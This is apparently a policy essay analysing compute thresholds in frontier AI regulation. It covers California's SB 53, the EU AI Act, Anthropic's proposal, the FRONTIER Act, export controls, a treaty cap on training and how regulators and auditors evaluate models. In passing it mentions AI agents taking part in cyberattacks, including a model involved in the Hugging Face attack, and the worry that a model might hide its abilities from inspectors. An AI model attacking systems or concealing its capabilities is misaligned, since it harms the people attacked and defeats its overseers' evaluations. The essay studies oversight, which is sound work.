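CSIS describes Illinois's recently approved SB 315 as similar in structure to the California and New York laws, but SB 315 requires third-party evaluation. As with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a required evaluation makes the threshold a filter only if the result changes the developer's duties.

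### Four developers under three tests

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers of models that require more than 10^25 operations, but only if the company also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In short:

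compute > 10^25 **and** (AI revenue > $500 million **or** AI research spending > $1 billion).

Its compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. It also has a size test, whereas the EU's presumption applies to companies of any size. Four imaginary developers, each offering a general-purpose language model in both California and the EU, illustrate how much this difference matters. Three of them, an established laboratory, a start-up and a small laboratory, earn all their revenue from AI. The start-up and the small laboratory each spend less than $1 billion a year on research.

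| Developer | Training compute and yearly revenue | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 2 × 10^26, $2 billion | Both tiers of duties | Presumed systemic risk | Covered |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26, $100 million | Lighter duties only | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| Retail group | 6 × 10^25, $50 billion | No duties | Presumed systemic risk | Covered if AI revenue or research spending is high enough |
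| Small laboratory | 3 × 10^25, $40 million | No duties | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |

The EU treats all four companies alike at first, although any of them may contest the presumption. The small laboratory probably has the best case, because its model is likely to be furthest behind the frontier, but preparing the case would also burden it the most.

SB 53 can give an established laboratory and a start-up different duties even if their models are identical. The start-up moves to the upper tier if its revenue exceeds $500 million in a calendar year, and it could delay this by a year by sending a few large invoices in January instead of December. The law doesn't cover a retail group with $50 billion in revenue unless the group trains a model above 10^26 operations.

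Under Anthropic's proposal, the retail group meets the size test if AI brings in more than 1 per cent of its revenue, or if it spends more than 2 per cent of its revenue on AI research. An online retailer with a cloud computing business would almost certainly qualify, while a supermarket chain with one ambitious chatbot project might not. SB 53 counts all revenue, so if a company has trained a large enough model, its grocery sales count towards the $500 million threshold.

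Anthropic's proposal could cover the retail group's model and leave out the start-up's, which used more than three times as much compute. If more compute indicates more danger, the proposal would regulate the less dangerous model. SB 53 avoids this by imposing light duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping SB 53's lower tier for all very large models and using Anthropic's test for the heavier duties.

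### Federal bills with cost and revenue tests

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft's heaviest duties would apply to companies that develop models above 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a summary by Mondaq (2026). These companies would have to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, report critical safety incidents, and undergo outside audits. The Act would override state laws that regulate the development of AI models for three years after it became law.

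Seven weeks later, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the earlier draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the single revenue figure with three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the duties in each. A company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

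| Tier | Size test, over the preceding 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond a model above 10^26 operations | A report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

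These are three-year totals, so the revenue test for the large tier averages only about $17 million a year, while the spending test averages about $333 million. Few companies could spend that much on AI and earn so little, so spending would usually decide whether a company is in the large tier. The start-up in the table above, with $100 million in yearly revenue, would move into the large tier if it spent $1 billion over three years, but SB 53 would leave it in the lower tier. The retail group and the small laboratory would have no duties under either act. The FRONTIER Act would also recalculate the totals every month, so a company that delayed an invoice by a month would stay out of the large tier for only one more month.

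Requiring a company to meet both a revenue and a spending threshold leaves a gap, however. A research company could raise $4 billion from investors, spend it all on training models, and sell nothing. It would stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor an audit. Anthropic's proposal would cover the same company if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, because meeting either threshold is enough. The gap would be worth closing, since companies that do not sell their models can still lose control of them or have them stolen.

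The definition of spending is also flawed because it includes money spent on security and evaluation. A company just below $1 billion could move into a higher tier by testing its models more thoroughly. These costs are probably too small a share of total spending to affect many companies, but they would be easy to exclude. The definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, would leave out a parent that owns a laboratory directly.

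The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower any of them. The bill nevertheless requires the official to set them so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The official could not comply if models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous. States probably could not act either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting.

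Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The compute threshold is only a filter for this power, which also depends on evidence about the model. The tiers alone determine the duties for audits, frameworks and reports.

### Sacks's objection to 10^25

Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published an outline of possible legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments before training and would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

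David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, responded the same day. He argued that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of the level of leading models, so the rules would reach developers of less capable systems (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He said the costs would be harder for small firms and independent developers to absorb, which would give well-funded laboratories an advantage. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an earlier post, from October, in which he wrote that the draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

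This would be a strong objection to a law that used 10^25 operations as its only test, because a moderately successful start-up can raise the estimated $7 million that a run of that size cost in 2024. But the framework also has a size test, which excludes the companies Sacks describes. The small laboratory in the table would come under the proposal only if it had more than 12 times its present revenue or spent 25 times its revenue on research. An independent developer who fine-tunes models at home is even further below these thresholds.

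With the size test in place, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 mainly adds smaller models from large AI companies and large companies that have trained only medium-sized models. Anthropic has models in the first group, if McCandlish's account of them is correct. The proposal would therefore place few of its new burdens on Anthropic's small rivals, so it seems unlikely to help Anthropic compete with them.

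Sacks's October post was about the draft bill, which could differ from the framework. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, takes its description of who would be covered from the framework. The draft therefore probably has the same size test, but neither account confirms it. If the test is missing or much weaker, Sacks is right about small firms.

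His objection is strongest over the long term. If computing prices keep halving every 2.1 years, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost about $1 million in 2030. Almost any software company could then afford one, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the size test. Anthropic would adjust that test's $500 million threshold for inflation, but not for growth in the AI industry. The framework also leaves open what counts as "AI-derived" revenue. If a company adds an AI assistant to accounting software that already earns $600 million a year, it is unclear how much of that revenue would count. If the term is read broadly, the law could in time cover many established software companies that train their own models.

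Most Silicon Valley companies are still far below the threshold, since a typical start-up earns far less than $500 million. The framework also has an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Past revisions have raised similar figures. In 2025 Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, a fifth of Anthropic's present figure, and California raised its own threshold fivefold that summer.

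The law may also burden small companies that have no duties under it. According to Mondaq's summary of the Great American AI Act, large developers will probably pass obligations on through their contracts with customers and suppliers. A start-up that builds its product on a covered model might then have to accept new restrictions or answer questions about how it uses the model. Any law that regulates large developers would create these burdens, and raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would not remove them.

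A low compute threshold does not by itself make a bill strict. The threshold in Anthropic's draft is 10^25, compared with 10^26 in the FRONTIER Act. Yet Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order.

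More seriously, the size test excludes dangerous models along with harmless ones. Anthropic accepts that developers may eventually need less compute to train dangerous models, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. The agency could cover a small company with a dangerous model by making that threshold an alternative to the existing tests, but the company would remain exempt if it had to meet the existing tests as well.

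### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should regulate companies rather than individual models. The laws would apply based mainly on a feature of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, and much less on the compute used for any one model. They think the risks come from a developer's activities as a whole, including how it uses its models internally and protects its secrets. They also doubt that training compute will stay informative as developers get more of a model's ability from other methods.

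Suppose a company trains ten models with 9 × 10^25 operations each. At $7 million for every 10^25 operations, each run costs $63 million and all ten cost $630 million. With salaries and experiments, the company could easily spend more than $1 billion a year. It would still have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, because none of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. A test based on research spending would cover the company even if it split its work among more models.

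The FRONTIER Act bases coverage only partly on a company's spending, which determines its tier only after one of its models has exceeded the compute threshold. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, nonetheless praised it for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. SB 53's July text came closer to regulating the company in one respect, since one very large model brought all of the developer's foundation models under the bill's duties.

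Some duties suit a company-wide trigger. A developer usually has one security system, one channel for employees to raise concerns and one set of rules for deciding what to release. An evaluation that clears one model does not show that the developer can do without these, because the next model may be dangerous and the same people will handle it. The lack of an exemption for harmless models therefore matters less for these duties than for a duty to test or restrict a particular model.

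Spending is still an imperfect guide to danger. A company that builds on other people's published methods can produce a capable model cheaply and stay below a spending threshold meant for the largest laboratories. Outsiders would also struggle to check the figure. Listed companies publish their total revenue, but few report their AI spending separately, and accountants have some discretion over whether to count an engineer's salary as AI research or ordinary software.

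A spending threshold can also cover companies whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving systems without training a model that could write malicious software or help design a pathogen. Requiring it to publish a plan for preventing AI-assisted biological attacks would make little sense. A legislature could exclude the carmaker by covering only companies that have also trained a general-purpose model above some modest amount of compute, perhaps 10^25 operations. This would resemble the hybrid trigger Anthropic proposes, but with spending as the main test and compute as the secondary one.

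## Licences and caps in which the number alone decides

A developer above the thresholds in California, New York or the European Union takes on new duties but may still train and sell its model. A compute threshold restricts developers much more when crossing it requires a licence or is prohibited. The United States adopted such a licence rule in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. Researchers have also proposed treaties that would cap training compute, though no country has enacted such a cap.

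### The export rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, tightened American export controls on advanced chips. It also added a control on model weights, which give anyone who copies them the model itself. This control covered certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private.

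The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to any foreign country, or to pass them on once they were abroad. An exception exempted many transfers to companies from 18 allied countries. For other transfers, officials were to start from a presumption of denial. Compute alone therefore determined whether a company needed permission, even if its test results were reassuring, and the presumption made refusal likely. If McCandlish's account is right, though, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below the threshold.

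The rule did not cover open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also released any closed model trained with less compute than the most compute-intensive open model. The effective threshold was therefore

the larger of 10^26 and *C*,

where *C* is the training compute of that open model. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models at the time, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the fixed figure applied. If someone had then published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model at 2 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence, while one at 4 × 10^26 still would.

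Restricting a closed model achieves little if foreign buyers can download an equally capable open one. But the exception compared the two models by compute, not by ability, so a badly trained open model could have exempted much better closed ones. A developer also couldn't qualify for the exception with evidence about its own model and had to wait for somebody else to publish an open model trained with more compute.

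Companies did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Shortly before that date, the bureau told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau promised to publish a formal withdrawal in the Federal Register and write a replacement. No company had to apply for a licence under the rule, so there is no record of how officials would have applied it.

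The government went on using export controls against AI models, but without a compute threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, over what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Officials may have had good evidence about those two models, but Anthropic had no way to check its plans against the order before training, as it could have done with a threshold of 10^26.

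### A ceiling on training runs

MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty with a much lower threshold and a much heavier consequence for exceeding it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

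The agreement sorts new training runs into three tiers:

| Training compute | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

MIRI starts the ban at 10^24 operations partly because it is uncertain how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues also point out that some models near the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above that limit. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. And because training methods keep improving, a model trained at the limit in a few years would be more capable than one trained at the limit now.

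In the middle tier, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had done research the agreement forbids.

Scher and colleagues give no separate reason for leaving the smallest runs alone, but their limit on chips suggests one. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at best. At half that rate, 16 of them would reach 10^22 operations in

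10^22 / (8 × 10^15) ≈ 1.25 × 10^6 seconds,

or about two weeks, and 10^24 in about four years. A cheat with a small hidden cluster could stray into the middle tier, but would need great patience to reach the top one.

The ban applies only to new training. A company could keep using Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above the limit, while a rival that trained a probably weaker model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement. This distinction makes sense in an agreement meant to stop frontier AI from advancing, though it would be absurd in a law meant to remove dangerous models from the market.

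Other proposals put the ceiling much higher. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a draft treaty whose main provision was a ban above an agreed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Their limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A threshold in the wrong part of that range would lead to too many or too few evaluations if it were used as a first filter, but if it were used as a cap, it would ban many harmless models or permit the ones the treaty was supposed to prevent.

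### When compute is the thing regulated

Most AI laws use training compute as a proxy for risk. Under such a law, evidence about a particular model's risk is always relevant, even if the procedure provides no way to consider it, because a harmless model above the threshold has been included by mistake.

A government can also limit the scale or speed of training itself, as a fishing quota limits the catch. An inspector who finds a boat over its quota doesn't need to know whether the extra fish were healthy, because the quota protects the stock that remains in the sea. Similarly, if a government wants the whole industry to build larger models more slowly, it is regulating compute itself, so proof that a developer's next model is harmless doesn't show that the developer should be allowed to go faster.

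These aims would lead to different choices if a test could establish before training exactly what a model would be able to do. A legislature that used compute as a stand-in for risk would replace the threshold with the test, but one that wanted to limit scale would keep the threshold.

The AI Diffusion rule used compute as a proxy for advanced capabilities, which it aimed to keep out of the wrong hands. Its exception for open models shows this, because the control no longer applied where those capabilities were presumably available for download. A threshold can therefore be only a rough measure of something else, even when evidence about a particular model has almost no effect on whether the threshold applies.

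The MIRI agreement is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues justify a low cap partly by the lack of reliable ways to predict dangerous capabilities, and a perfect test would remove that reason. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, since afterwards governments would have to control its use as well. In that sense compute is a proxy for how close AI is to superintelligence. But the agreement regulates compute in its own right, because evidence about a model would arrive too late and the parties do not trust each other. The limits could be lifted on evidence about the whole field, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to act as people intend), which no single developer can supply.

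How compute is counted also helps show what a cap is for. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives the example of limits of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The second limit covers compute that thresholds based only on training leave out. If a developer distills a model, Aguirre would add the teacher's compute to the student's, but he would not count discarded trial models. A developer could train ten models with 5 × 10^26 operations each, keep the best, and count only 5 × 10^26 operations instead of 5 × 10^27. This is reasonable if compute stands in for the abilities of the model that is kept. A cap meant to limit the industry's total training would have to count all ten runs.

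### Pacing by compute, by days and by safeguards

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to "pace" AI development, or control how fast it advances. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this meant in practice. The existing proposals differed in how much they relied on compute.

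Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest fixing how each company divides its computing power. For example, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. At most 5 per cent would be left for everything else. A company with 200,000 chips could therefore use no more than 10,000 for private research on more capable models, whatever the test results for any one model.

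This proposal comes about as close as any to regulating compute for its own sake. Yet Lifland and colleagues call it and two of their other options imperfect proxies for the real goal of lowering risk. They want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the percentages accordingly. The results would change the limit for every company without exempting any.

Amodei (2026) is also concerned with speed, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his sequel of 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. It rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

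Amodei proposes that a company be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

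The comparison holds up in a simple model. Suppose the next model requires *W* days of research with the help of the old one, the new model makes that research *s* times as fast, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. If the company keeps working with the old model in the meantime, the next model takes

*w* + (*W* − *w*) / *s* days.

With *W* = 240 and *s* = 2, the company needs 120 days without a wait and 165 days with a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, it needs 24 and 105 days. The wait adds 45 days in the first case and 81 in the second, so it delays a company more when AI speeds up research more. These inputs are invented. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, which would add only a week in the first case.

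The waiting period limits speed, so proof that the new model is well behaved would not obviously shorten it. In this respect it resembles a cap, except that the fixed number is in days. But before the wait begins, someone has to measure the model to decide whether it is "much more capable" than the last one.

Another of the principles would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. The outcome would depend on evidence about the particular model and its developer. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers this approach to limits on compute, and that he leaves the thresholds to the agency and suggests no values. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to the plan, lists among the conditions for blocking a model a defined administrative process, which the June order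 against Anthropic apparently lacked.

Amodei's essay therefore proposes separate measures for two aims that a compute cap combines: a waiting period to limit speed and tests to limit danger. Neither requires a ceiling on compute. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so compute could still help to decide who is covered. Anthropic's earlier framework identifies such companies partly by a threshold of 10^25 operations.

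### What inspectors can see

The best argument for a compute limit is that officials can enforce it without understanding the model. The blocking power Amodei proposes would be only as reliable as the tests it depends on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that a determined company would find hard to game. Rival governments have even less reason to accept each other's test results. An inspector who counts chips and the hours they run doesn't have to judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

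Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Governments can deny access to advanced chips, operations can be counted, and others can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. In one set of tests he cites, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic.

Those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tried the method on operators who disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms could be a problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs. Inspectors who can visit could manage a list of about 60 jobs, but a flag alone would be weak evidence for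 accusing a foreign government.

A tamper-resistant counter on each chip would be better evidence. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a treaty would depend on people with access to the buildings that house the chips, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors there from the start.

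### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Progress in algorithms is the most serious objection to a cap, because it lets developers build more capable models without breaking the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If a capability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / 3^*t*.

At that rate, a capability that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 after about 4.2 years. It would move from the prohibited tier to the edge of the unmonitored one without any change in the agreement. Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate they cite is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required about sevenfold.

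The coalition could lower its thresholds every year, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want that and doubt that it is possible. They would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

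Under these restrictions, officials must decide whether a mathematician's paper brings superintelligence closer, which takes far more judgement than comparing a training run with 10^24. The cap is a rule, but it remains meaningful only if officials also enforce a standard, in universities as well as data centres.

A limit could instead depend on the quality of the model. OpenAI suggested one on the same day as Amodei's essay, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and common benchmarks would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the model's loss, so a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 lowers it from about 7.4 to 6.7. A developer whose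 algorithm achieved the same fall with half the compute would not escape the limit. But to measure perplexity, inspectors need access to the model and a test text it was not trained on, and they need neither to enforce a cap on compute.

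## What regulators need when compute only flags a model

Enforcing a cap on compute mainly requires counting operations. A regulator who uses compute as a first filter also has to find out which of the large models it flags are dangerous. That takes staff, legal powers and procedures, and if a law leaves out any of these, its threshold can stop working as a first filter.

### Seven requirements

| What the regulator needs | What happens without it |
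|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Notices pile up unread, and developers in effect grade themselves |
| Access to models before and after release | Officials learn of a danger from the news, or miss what a later update added |
| Agreed tests | Two evaluators can reach opposite answers, and developers can dispute any result |
| Power to require information | Officials can examine only the developers that cooperate |
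| A deadline | Harmless models wait indefinitely, under whatever duties apply in the meantime |
| A standard for the decision | A test result has no settled consequence |
| A route of appeal | Nobody corrects mistakes or favouritism |

A proposal that OpenAI published in June 2026 lacks several of the things regulators need. It would require developers to submit frontier models, before release, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision analysis of the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The proposal doesn't define "severe risk", on which its evaluations depend. Researchers also have no accepted way to measure two of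 the dangers it names: loss of control, and AI systems that help build their own successors.

Definitions can take years to work out. Khan compares the proposal with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

The rule for a missed deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. In the earlier screening example, a threshold flagged 30 models, 9 of them dangerous, and evaluators were right 90 per cent of the time. If the regulator has staff for only 10 evaluations and picks the models at random, the outcome depends on what happens to the other 20 when the deadline passes.

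| | Dangerous models under full duties | Harmless models under full duties |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for all 30 evaluations | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Staff for 10, and untested models go free at the deadline | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Staff for 10, and untested models keep the duties | 8.7 | 14.7 |
| No evaluations, so the threshold alone decides | 9 | 21 |

If a regulator has too few evaluators, the scheme in the second row is little more than a notification scheme for most models, and under the scheme in the third row, compute comes close to determining a model's legal status. Both schemes use the same threshold and tests.

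### What officials have today

The European Union has the widest powers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate a model before release. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

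The office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies when its powers took effect, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It can also draw on the scientific panel's 60 members. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the office's lead scientific adviser.

The office first used its new powers in August, when it sent developers formal requests for information. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes them as legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the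 AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". That wording could matter, because a company does not have to answer a simple request under the Act's separate rules for certain AI systems. For general-purpose models, however, a company that ignores a request risks the same fines as for breaking its other duties under the Act, according to Mondaq's article.

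Requesting documents from a developer falls well short of testing its model. The AI Office may run its own evaluation if the information it receives is insufficient, so a developer that crosses 10^25 operations takes on the Act's duties at once, but its model may never be officially evaluated. The Commission is building its own secure test environments but has given no details. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

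CAISI has more testing experience but less power. Developers give it access voluntarily, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 kept that arrangement. After a dispute with the government that month, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for their tests. Developers can withdraw such promises. Money is another limit. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. At the invented price of $500,000 each, that would pay for 20 thorough evaluations, with nothing left for other work.

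The federal government has knowledge that no company or state can match, such as classified intelligence on biological and nuclear weapons. But Khan points out that using it to test models would take security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that don't yet exist in usable form.

The state offices mostly receive documents. New York's DIGIT had barely begun hiring by September. In California, developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. This arrangement is better suited to responding to accidents than to preventing them. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters.

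### Evaluators from outside government

Governments that don't have enough evaluators can license private ones. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that make California the first state to regulate who may audit AI.

SB 813 creates a class of *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must prove their competence and disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria, but an executive order of 18 September moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a state commission to write safety standards for these auditors. The final law instead asks the agency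 to consult working groups and consider existing standards.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may carry out AI audits that are necessary for compliance with state law from 1 January 2029. The register must be running by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The main conditions, according to Mondaq, are that auditors must keep their reports for ten years, may not review their own earlier work, and must describe the limits of each audit. The agency that runs the register can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General.

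Neither law requires an AI developer to hire an auditor. A version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes. California therefore has a compute threshold and will soon have approved evaluators, but a developer that crosses the threshold doesn't have to use them. The incentive to use them voluntarily is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer may find that benefit too vague to justify paying for an audit.

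Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires yearly outside audits from 2028. Yearly audits suit matters that change slowly, such as a company's security and its rules for deciding what to release. They are less useful for a particular model, because if a company releases it in February and the auditor arrives the following January, customers will already have been using it for 11 months.

The federal FRONTIER Act would have the very largest developers assessed continuously and create a market of licensed verifiers to do it. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that helped develop this approach, says the bill would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved unreliable. Fathom argues that this system would keep up with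 the science better than a testing method written into the statute.

### Who pays the evaluator

One objection is that a verifier depends on the companies it judges. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. METR's investigation of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators also relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't prove that METR was lenient, but free credits from the company under investigation are an awkward way to fund an independent inquiry.

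SB 813 allows a verifier to charge market rates if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter under audit at the client company within the previous 12 months.

A fixed fee removes the reward for a particular answer but not the wish for more business. Imagine an auditor who earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes for four more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor is

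0.25 × 4 × $2 million = $2 million,

or a full year's fee. If state officials assigned the evaluations, as California's November recommendations suggest, the developer could no longer punish a strict auditor by choosing another, although the auditor would have a new reason to please the officials.

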